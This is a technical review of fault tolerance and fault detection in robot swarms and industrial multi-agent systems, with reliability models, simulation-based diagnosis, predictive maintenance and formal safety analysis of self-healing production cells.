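Winfield's interpretation of these trials changed. In an early trial with two stuck robots, the other eight overcame the anchor. Winfield (2008), in *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*, took this as proof of very high fault tolerance, since a fifth of the robots had failed in the worst way. After the repeated runs and a calculation for larger swarms, Winfield (2010), in *Why large robot swarms (and maybe also multi-cellular life) need immune systems*, wrote that swarms of as few as 100 robots would almost certainly not work without some active defence against failed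 members.

### How many robots have to work

For that calculation, Bjerknes and Winfield replaced the earlier formula with a k-out-of-N model, in which a system of N parts works as long as at least k of them do. They assumed that robots fail independently and at a constant average rate. The chance that one robot still works after a time t is then

w = e^(−t/MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. The chance that exactly i robots out of N still work is C(N, i) × w^i × (1 − w)^(N−i), where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. Adding this up for every i from k to N gives the reliability of the swarm.

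They had no failure records for e-pucks, so they borrowed a mean time between failures of eight hours from a study of 13 other robots. They suspected that the e-puck's true figure was lower because of its battery connector. For a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, the model gives a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. The swarm moves about 12 centimetres a minute, so it would travel about 12 metres in the first 100 minutes, before its reliability starts to fall quickly.

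A stuck robot is worse than an absent one, but this calculation treats every failed robot as absent. It therefore implies that extra robots always help, and that a swarm of 40 can lose 35 if only five have to work.

### The prediction for forty robots

To include the anchoring effect, Bjerknes and Winfield changed k to a share of the swarm. One stuck robot in ten never stopped the swarm for good, but two sometimes did, so they assumed that 90% of the robots must work. They also worked out how escape time grows with swarm size.

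The swarm must move half its diameter, on average, to leave a failed robot behind. If the swarm is roughly circular, its diameter is proportional to the square root of N, the number of robots. Earlier work on this swarm had shown that its speed is inversely proportional to the square root of N. A swarm with four times as many robots must therefore move twice as far at half the speed, which takes four times as long, so the escape time is proportional to N. A swarm of ten robots with one stuck took 879 seconds to escape, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

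For 40 robots, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The escape takes 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds, or about 59 minutes.
2. With an MTBF of 8 hours (28,800 seconds), the chance that a given robot fails during that time is 1 − e^(−3,516/28,800), or about 0.115.
3. On average, 4.6 of the 40 robots fail before the swarm has escaped.
4. The swarm can afford to lose four. The chance that four or fewer fail is 0.51.

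The same steps give 0.97 for ten robots and 0.89 for 20. For 100 robots, the result is about one in 20,000, which explains Winfield's pessimism. At about 35 robots, the average share that fails during an escape reaches the permitted tenth. Beyond that size, new anchors tend to appear faster than the swarm can escape the old ones.

The turning point rises in proportion to the robots' MTBF. If the MTBF triples to 24 hours, the turning point rises to about 104 robots, and a swarm of 70 has a reliability of about 0.9.

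These figures are the chance that no more than a tenth of the robots fail during one escape, if the whole swarm is working at the start. They don't measure the chance of finishing a mission, which could last much longer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that their evidence came from swarms of ten robots and that the actual reliability might be "somewhat higher or lower". The difference could be large. The table below repeats the calculation for 40 robots, changing one assumption at a time.

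| Change | Reliability of 40 robots |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| MTBF of 6 hours | 0.26 |
| MTBF of 20 hours | 0.96 |
| Only half of all failures leave a stuck robot, and the rest do no harm | 0.91 |
| The escape takes 127.9 seconds per robot, as with two stuck robots in ten | 0.20 |
| The swarm can tolerate only one stuck robot, whatever its size | 0.05 |
| The swarm can tolerate 20% stuck robots | 0.97 |

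Carlson's MTBF range of 6 to 20 hours depends largely on what counts as a failure. The third change matters because the borrowed eight-hour figure covers failures of every kind, but the calculation treats every failure as a motor failure, the worst case.

The result is most sensitive to how many stuck robots the swarm can tolerate, and swarms of ten provide little evidence about that. If a swarm of ten can tolerate one stuck robot, the limit could be 10% of any swarm or one robot regardless of swarm size. Even for ten robots, the limit is uncertain. *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of the same rules with ten robots and ten runs per condition. The swarm reached the beacon after about 600 seconds without failures, about 700 with one stuck robot, and about 850 with two. With three,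 it never arrived. Two stuck robots therefore only delayed the simulated swarm, although they had caused the real swarm to fail in four runs out of ten.

The best evidence on larger swarms comes from robots that follow different rules. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots that try to keep a set distance from their neighbours. Robots stuck in place again acted as anchors, and the healthy ones clustered around them. For a given percentage of stuck robots, larger swarms appeared to do worse. If that also holds for the e-pucks, the share of stuck robots a swarm can tolerate shrinks as the swarm grows, and the 90% rule is too generous for big swarms. The comparison is indirect, though. The study measured how well the healthy robots lined up with one another, not whether they reached a destination, and its larger swarms lined up less well even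 without failures.

The escape time is also uncertain. In the two runs that Bjerknes and Winfield plotted, the robot failed at the front of the swarm, so the others had to move the swarm's whole diameter, rather than half of it, to leave the failed robot behind. If most runs were like this, 87.9 seconds per robot is too high for a failure in an average position. On the other hand, nobody measured whether a larger swarm pulls free of its anchors as easily as a swarm of ten.

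Still, most of these corrections only change the size at which the swarm stalls. It will stall at some size as long as the escape time grows with the swarm and the swarm can tolerate no more than a fixed share of stuck robots. If that share were 20%, a swarm would reach about an even chance of stalling at 75 robots instead of 40.

### Faults that are not independent

Both the FMEA and the reliability models assume that failures are independent. Winfield and Nembrini assumed that the parts of one robot fail separately, which they thought reasonable because each part is fairly self-contained, but the parts share a battery. Timmis and colleagues let four e-pucks run until their wheels stopped, and found that their lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. The FMEA lists power failure as the typical cause of a dead robot, which is the harmless case. As the batteries in these robots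 ran down, the robots first got stuck while still signalling, which is the most harmful case, and only later went dead.

This makes anchoring more common than the table suggests, but limits how long such an anchor lasts. By the model's figures, 40 robots need 59 minutes to escape from a stuck robot. If a flat battery is the cause, the stuck robot will shut down after about half that time and stop holding them back.

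The models also assume that robots fail independently, but robots that start work together on full batteries will probably run low together. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argued in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because it has no chain of command. Without a chain of command, a swarm can't fail by losing its leader, but a flaw in the robots' shared design can still cause a common-cause failure. If a bug has a 1% chance of stopping every motor at once, adding robots can't raise the swarm's reliability above 0.99. Winfield and colleagues did treat design errors as a separate problem, and proposed to tackle them with formal specification and proof.

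Disturbances from outside can also affect many robots at once. Winfield and Nembrini left these out of the FMEA and referred readers to Nembrini's earlier work on radio noise. The omission matters because the swarm relies on radio to stay together. They rated a radio failure as minor on the assumption that only a few robots would get lost while the rest carried on. Strong interference could cut off most of the robots at once, and the swarm might not survive. An analyst could add a row for interference, but would have to rate it without assuming that only a few robots are affected.

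### Other tasks

The effect of a stuck robot depends on the job. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguished team work, where the result comes from robots interacting, from parallel work, where each robot could do the job alone and adding more only speeds it up. They expected the k-out-of-N model to hold for any team work, but considered their escape-time figures specific to their own swarm.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) simulates work that is closer to parallel. Groups of 5 to 20 robots collected resources for 15 minutes, while between 20% and 60% of them developed sensor or motor faults. In open space, a motor failure could severely hamper the affected robot but had little or no effect on the others. Where the robots had to pass through corridors, a breakdown outside the corridors could even help, because it reduced the traffic inside. The swarm performed worse when too few working robots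 were left, or when some of them depended on a failed robot.

Winfield's warning about swarms of 100 is therefore too broad if it covers every task, but it is well founded for swarms that have to travel as a group. Bjerknes and Winfield saw two ways to make these swarms larger, which were to build more reliable robots or to enable the robots to diagnose one another. Diagnosis is hard when a robot fails only partially, because a stuck robot that still signals looks much like a healthy one that has paused.

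## Robots that detect and deal with each other's faults

Adding robots does not fix the anchoring effect, so the swarm has to find and deal with its faulty members. Robots could check themselves and report any faults, but a robot with a dead battery or a frozen program can't diagnose itself, and one with a broken transmitter can't report what it finds. In these cases, neighbouring robots have to detect the fault.

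### Watching for a missing flash

In 2009, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo published an early method inspired by fireflies that flash in unison, which Millard (2016) describes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*. The robots flash their lights at regular intervals and synchronise with their neighbours until the whole group flashes together. If a robot stops flashing, the others treat it as failed. A working robot drives over and grips it to simulate a repair, and after 15 seconds the failed robot goes back to work.

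This method finds dead robots but misses the more harmful stuck ones, which keep flashing in time with the others.

### Comparing a neighbour with a simulation

An observer can tell a stuck robot from one that has paused only if it knows what the robot should be doing. Millard gave each robot a simulator and a copy of its neighbours' control program. A stationary neighbour is probably healthy if the program would have made it pause in that situation, but something is wrong if the program would have made it drive off.

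In the first version, the simulator predicted where a robot would go next. Millard tried this on a single real e-puck with a slow left wheel. Comparing prediction and reality after 10 seconds worked best. After 5 seconds the fault had barely shown, and after 15 the simulation had drifted too far from reality. Prediction is harder in a swarm, where every encounter adds uncertainty and a robot out of sight can change the path of one in view. Millard therefore switched to checking the recent past, when the movements of the other robots are already known. A check covers five seconds:

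1. The observer records the positions of all robots within 40 centimetres. The robots also broadcast their headings, the state of their control programs and what they have seen of their own neighbours.
2. The observer picks a neighbour, A, and sets up a simulation with every robot where it was five seconds ago.
3. It replays the recorded movements of all the robots except A. The simulated A runs its control program and reacts to the others.
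4. It repeats this 30 times, because noise in the sensors and motors makes A finish in a slightly different place each time.
5. It draws a boundary around the 30 endpoints. If the real A finished outside the boundary, the observer classes it as faulty.

The endpoints can form separate clusters, for example if A might have turned either way to avoid another robot, so a circle would be a poor boundary. Millard instead placed a small bell curve, K, over each endpoint e₁ to e₃₀ and averaged them:

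p(x) = (1/30) × [K(x − e₁) + … + K(x − e₃₀)]

The result estimates how likely a healthy robot is to finish near point x. The observer finds the lowest value of p among the 30 endpoints and flags A if the value at A's real position is lower.

### What the method caught

Millard tested this version only in simulation, on ten e-pucks that followed a grouping rule like the one in the Bristol trials but had no beacon to reach. For each type of fault, Millard ran 100 trials of 400 seconds, each with one faulty robot.

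| Fault | Effect on the robot | Checks that caught it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Both motors dead | Stands still but keeps signalling | 99% |
| Right motor at half speed | Veers to the right | 99% |
| Corrupted status messages | Moves normally but broadcasts random data about its program | 97% |
| Intermittent power | Stops for two seconds at random moments | 95% |
| Faulty control program | Sometimes switches behaviour at random | 93% |
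| Sensor dead | Moves back and forth, ignoring its neighbours | 80% |
| Sensor blind in front | Fails to avoid robots ahead of it | 56% |

Motor failure, which the swarm FMEA ranked as the worst fault, was among the easiest to detect, partly because healthy robots in this swarm rarely stand still. In a task with long pauses, a motor failure would go undetected until the robot was due to move.

A blind robot's fault is harder to detect because the robot has no observations to share. The observer's simulation may therefore lack the robots that the blind robot should have avoided. The simulated robot then ignores them too, which makes the real one appear healthy.

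False alarms are a serious problem. About a quarter of the checks on healthy robots flagged them as faulty. Each observer checked about three neighbours every five seconds, so a healthy robot would be falsely flagged roughly nine times a minute. If one robot in ten has dead motors, about 70% of alarms will be for healthy robots. An observer could raise an alarm only when a majority of its recent checks find a fault. In one example, requiring a majority over six checks removed every false alarm about healthy robots, but waiting delays detection and misses more real faults.

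Real robots would probably do worse than the simulated ones, which could sense positions to within a millimetre or two. When Millard raised the standard deviation of the error from 1 millimetre to 5, false alarms became too frequent for the detector to be useful. The e-puck's real position-sensing board has an average error of 24 millimetres. The observers also made their predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the real world, so the predictions could not drift from it as they had with the real e-puck.

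The simulation also takes a lot of computation. Simulating three neighbours 30 times each, for five seconds per repeat, adds up to 450 seconds of simulation for every five seconds of real time, so the simulator has to run 90 times faster than real time. A 400-second trial took at least an hour on a machine that did the work of all ten robots. Millard suggested starting with a check that needs less computation and running the full simulation only when something looked wrong. Shefi and colleagues describe one such check, in which a robot watches its neighbours' motion and can mark an unusually slow one as faulty. This needs no messages, but it could easily mark a robot as faulty when it has a good reason to be slow.

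### Sending worn robots home before they fail

In Millard's trials, faults were present from the start, but many real faults develop gradually, as dirt builds up on a motor or sensor. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe asked whether a swarm does better if worn robots return for maintenance before they fail.

In the simulation, each motor and sensor has a condition d, which starts at 1. Every second, d may drop by 0.01, with a probability between 1% and 15% that varies from part to part. Condition affects the robot as follows:

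- top speed = 0.22 m/s ÷ (1 + e^(−5(2d − 1)))
- motor power = maximum power ÷ (1 + e^(−10(1.11 − d)))
- sensing range = 4 m × √d

| Condition | Top speed (share of maximum) | Motor power (share of maximum) | Sensing range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 75% | 4.0 m |
| 0.8 | 95% | 96% | 3.6 m |
| 0.6 | 73% | 99% | 3.1 m |
| 0.4 | 27% | 100% | 2.5 m |

A worn motor draws more power well before it slows down, which gives the swarm an early warning. The detector compares each robot's speed, turning and power use with those of the other robots. It treats a pattern as more suspect if it persists in one robot or resembles a stored example of a fault, and less suspect if other robots show it too. In a test with ten robots, the detector flagged motors at a median condition of 0.63 and sensors at 0.52.

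O'Keeffe compared two responses to an alarm. In the predictive response, the robot drives back to base for maintenance or replacement. If it breaks down on the way, it stays where it stopped and the swarm gets no replacement. In the reactive response, the robot shuts down on the spot and becomes an obstacle, and a new robot starts from the base. O'Keeffe measured how many resources the swarm collected in 15 minutes. In some trials the robots knew their own positions, while in others they could find their way only through a chain of robots reaching back to the base.

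The table shows how much the predictive swarm's median haul differed from that of two versions of the reactive swarm. One used the same detector. The other had perfect detection, set to the condition at which shutting robots down worked best.

| Setting | Robots | Reactive, same detector | Reactive, perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena, known positions | 5 | +64% | −6% |
| | 10 | +110% | −3% |
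| | 20 | +137% | +6% |
| Open arena, chain to base | 5 | −60% | −78% |
| | 10 | +109% | −1% |
| | 20 | +209% | +3% |
| Corridors, known positions | 5 | +76% | −16% |
| | 10 | +65% | −1% |
| | 20 | +96% | +20% |
| Corridors, chain to base | 10 | +950% | +50% |
| | 20 | +100% | +16% |

The large gains over the same detector overstate the predictive approach's advantage, because a motor condition of 0.63 is a good point at which to send a robot home but too early to abandon one that still works fairly well. The comparison with perfect detection is biased against the predictive swarm, which still had to rely on its imperfect detector. In that comparison, the predictive swarm did worse in all three cases with five robots and better in all four with twenty. With ten, it did about the same, except in the corridors when the robots relied on a chain, where it did clearly better.

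The worst result came from five robots that relied on a chain in the open arena. Five are too few to cover the distance, so they spread out to the limit of their range and get stuck. In the reactive swarm, each shutdown brings a new robot to the base. The new robot can use the chain the others have formed, and it often collects resources for a while before it gets stuck too.

Even where the two approaches tie, the predictive one has the advantage of keeping the robots for reuse. But it needs a base that worn robots can reach, and it can't help with sudden faults, such as a robot getting caught on a rock.

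### When the observer is wrong

Millard's scores count only checks by healthy robots, but a faulty observer may misjudge its neighbours. Voting would only partly solve this. Several viewpoints can correct one robot's mistake, but the faulty robots vote too, and if the healthy ones share an error, a majority will reinforce it. Millard also suggested that robots compare their reports. If robot C sees that robots A and B are close together but A never reports B, A's sensor is probably faulty.

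A healthy observer can also wrongly flag a neighbour that is handling another robot's fault. Suppose robot B finds that robot C is faulty and goes to help. Robot A's simulation of B covers only B's normal task, so A flags B as faulty. To avoid this, A would have to simulate B's own checks, including B's simulation of C, and if A and B watch each other, the simulations never end. Robots could announce a rescue so that the others suspend their checks, but then no robot would notice a fault that occurred during the rescue.

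The detector has similar trouble when normal behaviour changes. Millard's method needs an up-to-date copy of the control program, so it fails if robots learn new behaviour while operating. The robots could broadcast each change, or learn what is normal by watching one another, though faulty robots would then distort what counts as normal.

Tarapore and colleagues, whose work Millard reviews, needed no copy because their method treats whatever most nearby robots do as normal. It still works when the whole swarm switches tasks, but it fails when most nearby robots are faulty. Millard's detector still caught a median of at least 90% of faults when six in ten robots were faulty. O'Keeffe's detector also compares robots with one another, so it could probably miss a common-cause failure such as dust clogging every motor at the same rate.

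### When removing a robot does more harm than keeping it

Shutting down a faulty robot stops it from anchoring a travelling swarm, but it can cause other problems. In O'Keeffe's corridors, shut-down robots sometimes blocked the way completely, and even in the open arena they tended to form clusters. A working robot takes time to get round a shut-down one, so it is more likely to fail nearby, and each failure enlarges the obstacle. Other robots may also need the faulty robot as a link in the chain they use to find their way, so removing it can strand them.

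False alarms can also take healthy robots out of service. If a task needs a minimum number of working robots, frequent false alarms could bring the swarm below that number sooner than the faults would.

An FMEA could help the robots decide when to act. For example, shutting down a robot with a failed beacon sensor would waste a useful robot, because that fault hardly affects the swarm. But the robots would need to know which fault they had found, and Millard's detector shows only that something is wrong. Millard proposed, but did not test, an extension in which the observer simulates its neighbour with each known fault and picks the one that best matches the neighbour's behaviour. The robots could then look up that fault and its remedy in the FMEA.

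When some robots fail, the others can also redistribute the work. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tested how a swarm handled robot failures during foraging, moving through a corridor in formation, and search and rescue. In the rescue task, the remaining robots redistributed the jobs of searching, relaying messages and responding. The paper describes these as representative tests, not a guarantee for the worst case.

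### Safety questions that fault detection leaves open

A swarm can be unsafe even when every robot works. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. Its example is a hypothetical swarm of 100 floating "bubblebots" that measure pollution in a harbour and show their readings as coloured lights.

| Question | What it covers in the harbour |
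|---|---|
| 1. Is the use ethical? | Privacy and possible harm to those who use the harbour |
| 2. Is it legal? | Environmental, harbour and maritime rules; perhaps insurance |
| 3. Can anyone analyse its failures? | A "black box" record of what the robots sensed, sent and did |
| 4. Can users intervene? | A broadcast message that stops the robots and gathers them for collection |
| 5. Can one robot cause physical harm? | Seabirds or fish might eat it; a leaking shell |
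| 6. Can the swarm cause physical harm? | Robots crowding together and damaging boats; disturbed wildlife |
| 7. Can one robot's behaviour be unsafe? | Flickering or wrong colours that alarm people |
| 8. Can the swarm's behaviour be unsafe? | Missed pollution, or a false alarm that disrupts the harbour |
| 9. Can someone hack one robot? | Hijacked messages or a replaced control program |
| 10. Can someone subvert the swarm? | Planted robots with false readings; fake pollutants |

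Hunt and Hauert mention fault detection by other robots only under question 7, as a way to make a failed robot more visible. This detection could also help with question 8 when the cause is a faulty robot, and a log of alarms would be useful for question 3.

Even under question 7, detection covers only some of the causes. Hunt and Hauert list poor programming as one of them, and Millard's method can't find a programming mistake that all the robots share. The observing robot compares its neighbour with a simulation that runs the same program, so both make the same mistake. A hacked bubblebot that moved normally but reported clean water would also go undetected, because the method checks only where a robot ends up.

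For question 6, there may be no faulty robot to find. A hundred healthy bubblebots could drift into the same corner and damage a boat even though each one followed its program correctly. Hunt and Hauert propose building a safeguard against dense crowding into the swarm's rules before it enters the water.

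## Industrial plants: agents that handle known and unknown faults

Millard's robots could detect that a neighbour was faulty, but not what was wrong with it. Detection alone is rarely enough in a factory, because a worn bearing and a blocked filter need different repairs. A pump stays in one place and does the same job for years, so engineers can program the software in advance with the faults to expect and the symptoms each one produces.

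### Following a worn bearing through the agents

*Agents-based design for fault management systems in industrial processes* (Cerrada, Cardillo and colleagues, 2007) divides the work of finding and fixing faults among eight kinds of agent.

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Observer | Watches the process for outright failures and checks whether planned maintenance took place |
| Detector | Decides whether a piece of equipment is healthy, deteriorating or broken |
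| Finder | Locates the fault |
| Diagnostician | Identifies the failure mode, its cause and its consequences |
| Predictor | Estimates when a developing fault will become a failure |
| Coordinator | Calls on the detector, finder, diagnostician and predictor, and writes the long-term maintenance plan |
| Controller | Turns that plan into a daily or weekly one that fits the available staff and spare parts |
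| Actuator | Carries out scheduled and urgent maintenance |

They built a prototype and applied it to the pumping system of a swimming pool, which has to deliver more than 7 gallons (26 litres) of water a minute. No real pump was involved. A program generated the events, and the agents covered only the main pump and the main filter. In the published example, a bearing in the pump's motor wears out:

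1. The controller's plan calls for a vibration check on the bearing, so it orders one.
2. The coordinator receives the order and calls on the pump's detector.
3. At time 150 (the unit could be a week or a month), the detector finds a fault.
4. The coordinator asks the diagnostician for the failure mode and the cause. The answer is a damaged bearing, worn out by age.
5. The coordinator asks the predictor how long the pump has left. The answer is 40 time units.
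6. The coordinator orders a new bearing and sends the order to the actuator.

The design also covers missed maintenance. The observer reports the task, and the coordinator looks for a new date. If the coordinator can't find one, it alerts a person.

The trial showed that the agents could exchange the right messages in the right order, and Cerrada and colleagues claimed no more than that. It did not show whether the detector could recognise a worn bearing from the noisy vibrations of a real motor. They left the coordinator's decision-making method to future work.

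### How much of this is an FMEA

The agents' knowledge of the bearing would fit in one row of a failure table. The failure mode is a damaged bearing, the cause is wear, the symptom is vibration, and the remedies are regular vibration checks and replacement. Cerrada and colleagues took these entries from an earlier paper and never mentioned FMEA. They did not describe checking the pump part by part for every way it could fail, and their example has no severity ratings. The diagnostician is supposed to analyse consequences and add new failure modes, but the example includes neither. The agents' knowledge is closer to a repair manual than to an FMEA, since it covers the faults somebody chose to include.

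Bayanifar (2017), in *Agent-based mechanism for smart distributed dependability and security supervision and control*, a doctoral thesis from Magdeburg, did give agents a modified FMEA table to use during operation. The test system was a model conveyor that carries wooden blocks past two robots, which push each block onto the right table. The failure table lists six problems:

| Failure | Symptom | Response |
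|---|---|---|
| Belt runs slowly | Block reaches the pusher late, but within the time allowed between blocks | Ask maintenance to check the belt and motor |
| Belt stops | Block is overdue at both the pusher and the table | Stop the conveyor, reschedule, call maintenance and order parts |
| Pusher fails | Block is overdue at the table | Stop the process and request parts and a repair |
| Pusher needs servicing | Number of pushes reaches a set limit | Stop the line and call maintenance |
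| Network attack | More data traffic than expected | Trace the affected channel and switch to another |
| No block loaded | Loading sensors detect nothing | Stop the line, call staff and reschedule |

A monitoring agent reports the symptoms, an analyser looks up the failure that matches that combination of symptoms, and a decision-making agent looks up the response. If a block never reaches its table, the agents attribute the failure to the pusher if the block got that far, and to the belt otherwise. But a dead sensor at the pusher could produce the same symptoms as a stopped belt, and the lookup table has no row for a failed sensor.

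Bayanifar left the severity entry blank for all six failures. The thesis proposes a formula for severity, which multiplies the probability of damage to each neighbouring component by the severity of that damage and adds up the results, but it gives no numbers to use in the formula. The agents can therefore respond to a failure but can't tell which of two failures to deal with first. In a separate simulation of a broken robot arm, the decision-making agent asked three other units to take over the work. They bid 640, 550 and 780 units of cost, and the agent chose the lowest bid.

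For symptoms that match no row, Bayanifar's design has a second analyser that consults the agents of other components. All three of the thesis's demonstrations, however, involve failures that the agents already know. (The aircraft case later in this report starts from a much fuller safety analysis.)

### Keeping the rest of the machine running

Agents can sometimes respond usefully to a fault that nobody has listed. Wang, Jazdi and Goehner (2014), in *An Agent-Based Concept for Problem Management Systems to Enhance Reliability*, observed that one defective component often stops a whole machine, even though many of the machine's functions do not need that component. Their design, from the University of Stuttgart, has one agent for each type of component: sensors, actuators, computing units, the two kinds of communication link, and the user interface. A coordination agent works with all of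 these agents.

When a component fails, its agent checks whether the problem affects other components. If it doesn't, and the agent has a stored remedy, the agent applies it and calls maintenance if the remedy isn't enough. If there is no stored remedy, or if several components are affected, the agents negotiate with the coordinator. The coordinator consults a database of the machine's functions and past solutions, and can search a remote server for similar problems in other machines. It then looks for functions that can continue without the defective part. The user can accept or reject its decision, and the coordinator stores any solution for next time.

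The main example is an industrial coffee machine. When the drip tray fills up, the machine stops, so a person who only wants hot water can't get any. Nobody considered this case during development, and the machine's only stored remedy is to wait for someone to empty the tray. In the proposed system, the sensor agent reports the full tray, and the coordinator determines that the machine can still supply hot water. In a second example, the motor that brings goods into a warehouse breaks down, but the warehouse can still store the goods already inside and deliver them to users.

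For an "unknown" fault, Wang and colleagues assumed that an existing diagnosis system can already identify the defective component and that only the cause and the remedy are missing. The coordinator can work without the cause if it has information on which functions depend on which components. It therefore needs the effects columns of the FMEA table but not the cause column.

The list of those effects has to be complete, though. A designer may have made the coffee machine stop because any more liquid, including hot water, could overflow the tray. If the database lists the tray as needed only for coffee, the coordinator will restore hot water and risk the overflow that the stop was meant to prevent. An agent needs to know why a shutdown exists before overriding it, and a list of functions and components does not contain that information.

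The 2014 paper reports no test. Wang and colleagues were still building the system for a coffee machine and a model warehouse. A follow-up by Wang, Jazdi and Göhner, *An intelligent multi-agent based problem management system for industrial automation systems*, describes agents that analyse the effect and scope of an unknown problem, then send the machine a list of the functions it can still use.

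Other agents can also help identify the defective component, which can be difficult. In *Collaborative fault tolerance for cyber–physical systems* (Piardi, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), an agent that is unsure about a reading sends the data to selected peers. Each peer judges the data with its own model, and the first agent combines the answers, for example by majority vote. In tests on temperature and humidity sensors in a model warehouse, this method detected faults more accurately than agents working alone and was competitive with a central detector. In a companion paper on diagnosis, Piardi, Costa and colleagues (2025) found that collaboration also made agents significantly better at distinguishing three kinds of sensor fault: drift, constant bias and loss of precision.

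### Inventing a remedy and trying it in simulation

The Stuttgart coordinator works around faults, while the system in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose corrections. Because a wrong proposal could damage the plant, the system first tries it on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant's current state. A validation program checks the result against fixed rules. If the proposal fails, a second language-model agent receives the reasons and suggests an improvement.

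The system was tested on a simulated mixing plant with four tanks, eight valves and a pump. A pipe was clogged, and the correct response was to increase the pump's power. The tests used two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, with three different descriptions of the plant. Each run called for 15 control actions.

| Model | Description of the plant | Correct actions | Revised proposals |
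|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain text | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Engineering diagrams | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Simulation code | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Plain text | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Engineering diagrams | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Simulation code | 12 | 10 |

Most of the errors were missed pump actions, the part of the task that dealt with the fault. Both models are old, and newer ones might do better, but a better model would not remove the design's limits. A digital twin can test a remedy only if it reproduces the fault, and this simulation had a built-in setting for clogged pipes. For an unanticipated fault, someone or something would first have to work out how to simulate it. It is also unclear how much the models had to discover for themselves. Gill and colleagues wrote that the model had to detect the problem from sensor values, but their published algorithm lists the fault type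 among its inputs.

A more worrying problem arises when every proposal fails. In the general design, a separate safety system then shuts down the plant or calls a person, but the experiment's algorithm sends the last proposal to the plant anyway. That does no harm in a simulation, but a real plant would carry out an action that had just failed its safety check.

### Protecting the agents that others depend on

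All these designs add agents that can fail. Cerrada and colleagues assumed that their agents would always be available. If their coordinator crashed, the detector could still find a worn bearing, but nothing would order the replacement. Designers usually protect against such failures by keeping copies of an agent on other computers, but copies use memory and processing time, so a large system can't have many copies of every agent.

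In *Toward Fault-Tolerant Multi-agent Systems*, Guessoum, Briot and colleagues proposed giving the most copies to whichever agents matter most at the time. They used passive copies, which stay idle while one active copy works and regularly saves its state. If the active copy fails, another takes over from the last saved state. Recovery would be faster if every copy worked at once, but agents do not always behave predictably, so the copies could start to make different decisions.

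To decide how many copies each agent gets, a monitor agent on each computer records events such as the number of messages that the local agents send and receive. From these records, the system estimates a dependence Wᵢⱼ between each pair of agents i and j, and updates it at regular intervals. The weight of agent i is the sum of its dependences:

wᵢ = Wᵢ₁ + Wᵢ₂ + … + Wᵢₙ

The number of copies then rises in proportion to the weight, from a minimum r to a maximum R:

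copies of agent i = r + (wᵢ ÷ largest weight) × (R − r)

Suppose a plant allows between one and five copies of each agent, and dependence is the number of messages exchanged. A coordinator with a weight of 60 gets five copies, and a diagnostician with a weight of 30 gets three. An emergency-stop agent that exchanges only three messages gets 1.2, which rounds to one.

An FMECA would probably rank these agents differently because it accounts for severity. The emergency-stop agent would be near the top even if it had not sent a message all year. Guessoum and colleagues argued that nobody can determine an agent's criticality before the system runs, because it depends on relationships that keep changing. This is a good argument against relying only on a fixed rating. If one of the plant's two diagnosticians fails, the other becomes far more important, and a table from the design stage will not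 reflect that. But a message count measures how busy an agent is, not how much harm its failure would do. Engineers could combine the two methods by using the FMECA to set each agent's minimum number of copies and letting the monitors add more.

Copies also run the same program as the original, so a bug that crashes the coordinator may crash every copy that takes over. Guessoum and colleagues had built their model into an agent platform and were developing small trial applications, including a shared diary and a crisis management system, but the paper gives no results from them.

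### When the system repairs the hazard

Self-repair also complicates the safety analysis. In *Safety and Dependability Analysis of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006) argued that FMEA and fault trees do not directly fit systems that can reorganise themselves. A self-healing system may recover after a component failure causes a hazard. An analysis that stops when the hazard occurs would miss this recovery and rate the system no better than an ordinary one.

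Their example is a production cell with three robots and two transport carts. Each workpiece needs a hole, a screw in the hole, and a final tightening, in that order. Every robot has the tools for all three tasks but performs only one at a time, because changing tools is slow. If the drill in use breaks, an ordinary cell stops until someone repairs the drill. The self-healing cell gives the drilling to another robot, gives the robot with the broken drill a different task, and changes the carts' routes to keep the steps in order. The hazard here is that the cell can't process workpieces correctly.

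Güdemann and colleagues adapted a method that finds which combinations of failures can cause a hazard. For an ordinary system, a set of failures is critical if the hazard can occur without any failure from outside the set. For a self-healing system, they counted a set as critical only if the hazard can occur and then last forever. In the notation of temporal logic, the two conditions are:

- Ordinary system: E (λ until H)
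- Self-healing system: E (λ until EG (H ∧ λ))

E means that at least one possible run of the system meets the condition. H is the hazard, and λ means that no failure outside the set is present. EG (H ∧ λ) means that, in at least one possible continuation, H and λ both stay true from then on.

A model checker, a program that explores the possible behaviour of a system model, tests the sets. The cell has nine tools that can break, so there are 512 possible sets. The program can skip many of them, because adding failures to a critical set always gives another critical set. The results list only minimal sets, which stop being critical if any one failure is removed. An FMEA can still suggest which sets to test first.

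| Production cell | Minimal critical sets | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 sets of one failure | 1 |
| Self-healing | 6 sets of three and 9 sets of four | 3.6 |
| Self-healing, but the reorganisation can fail | The same 15 sets, plus 9 sets of two | 3 |

Each set of three is either the same tool on every robot or every tool on one robot. Each set of four leaves two robots with only one working tool each, the same tool on both. If the reorganisation itself can fail, that failure and a single broken tool are enough to stop the cell permanently.

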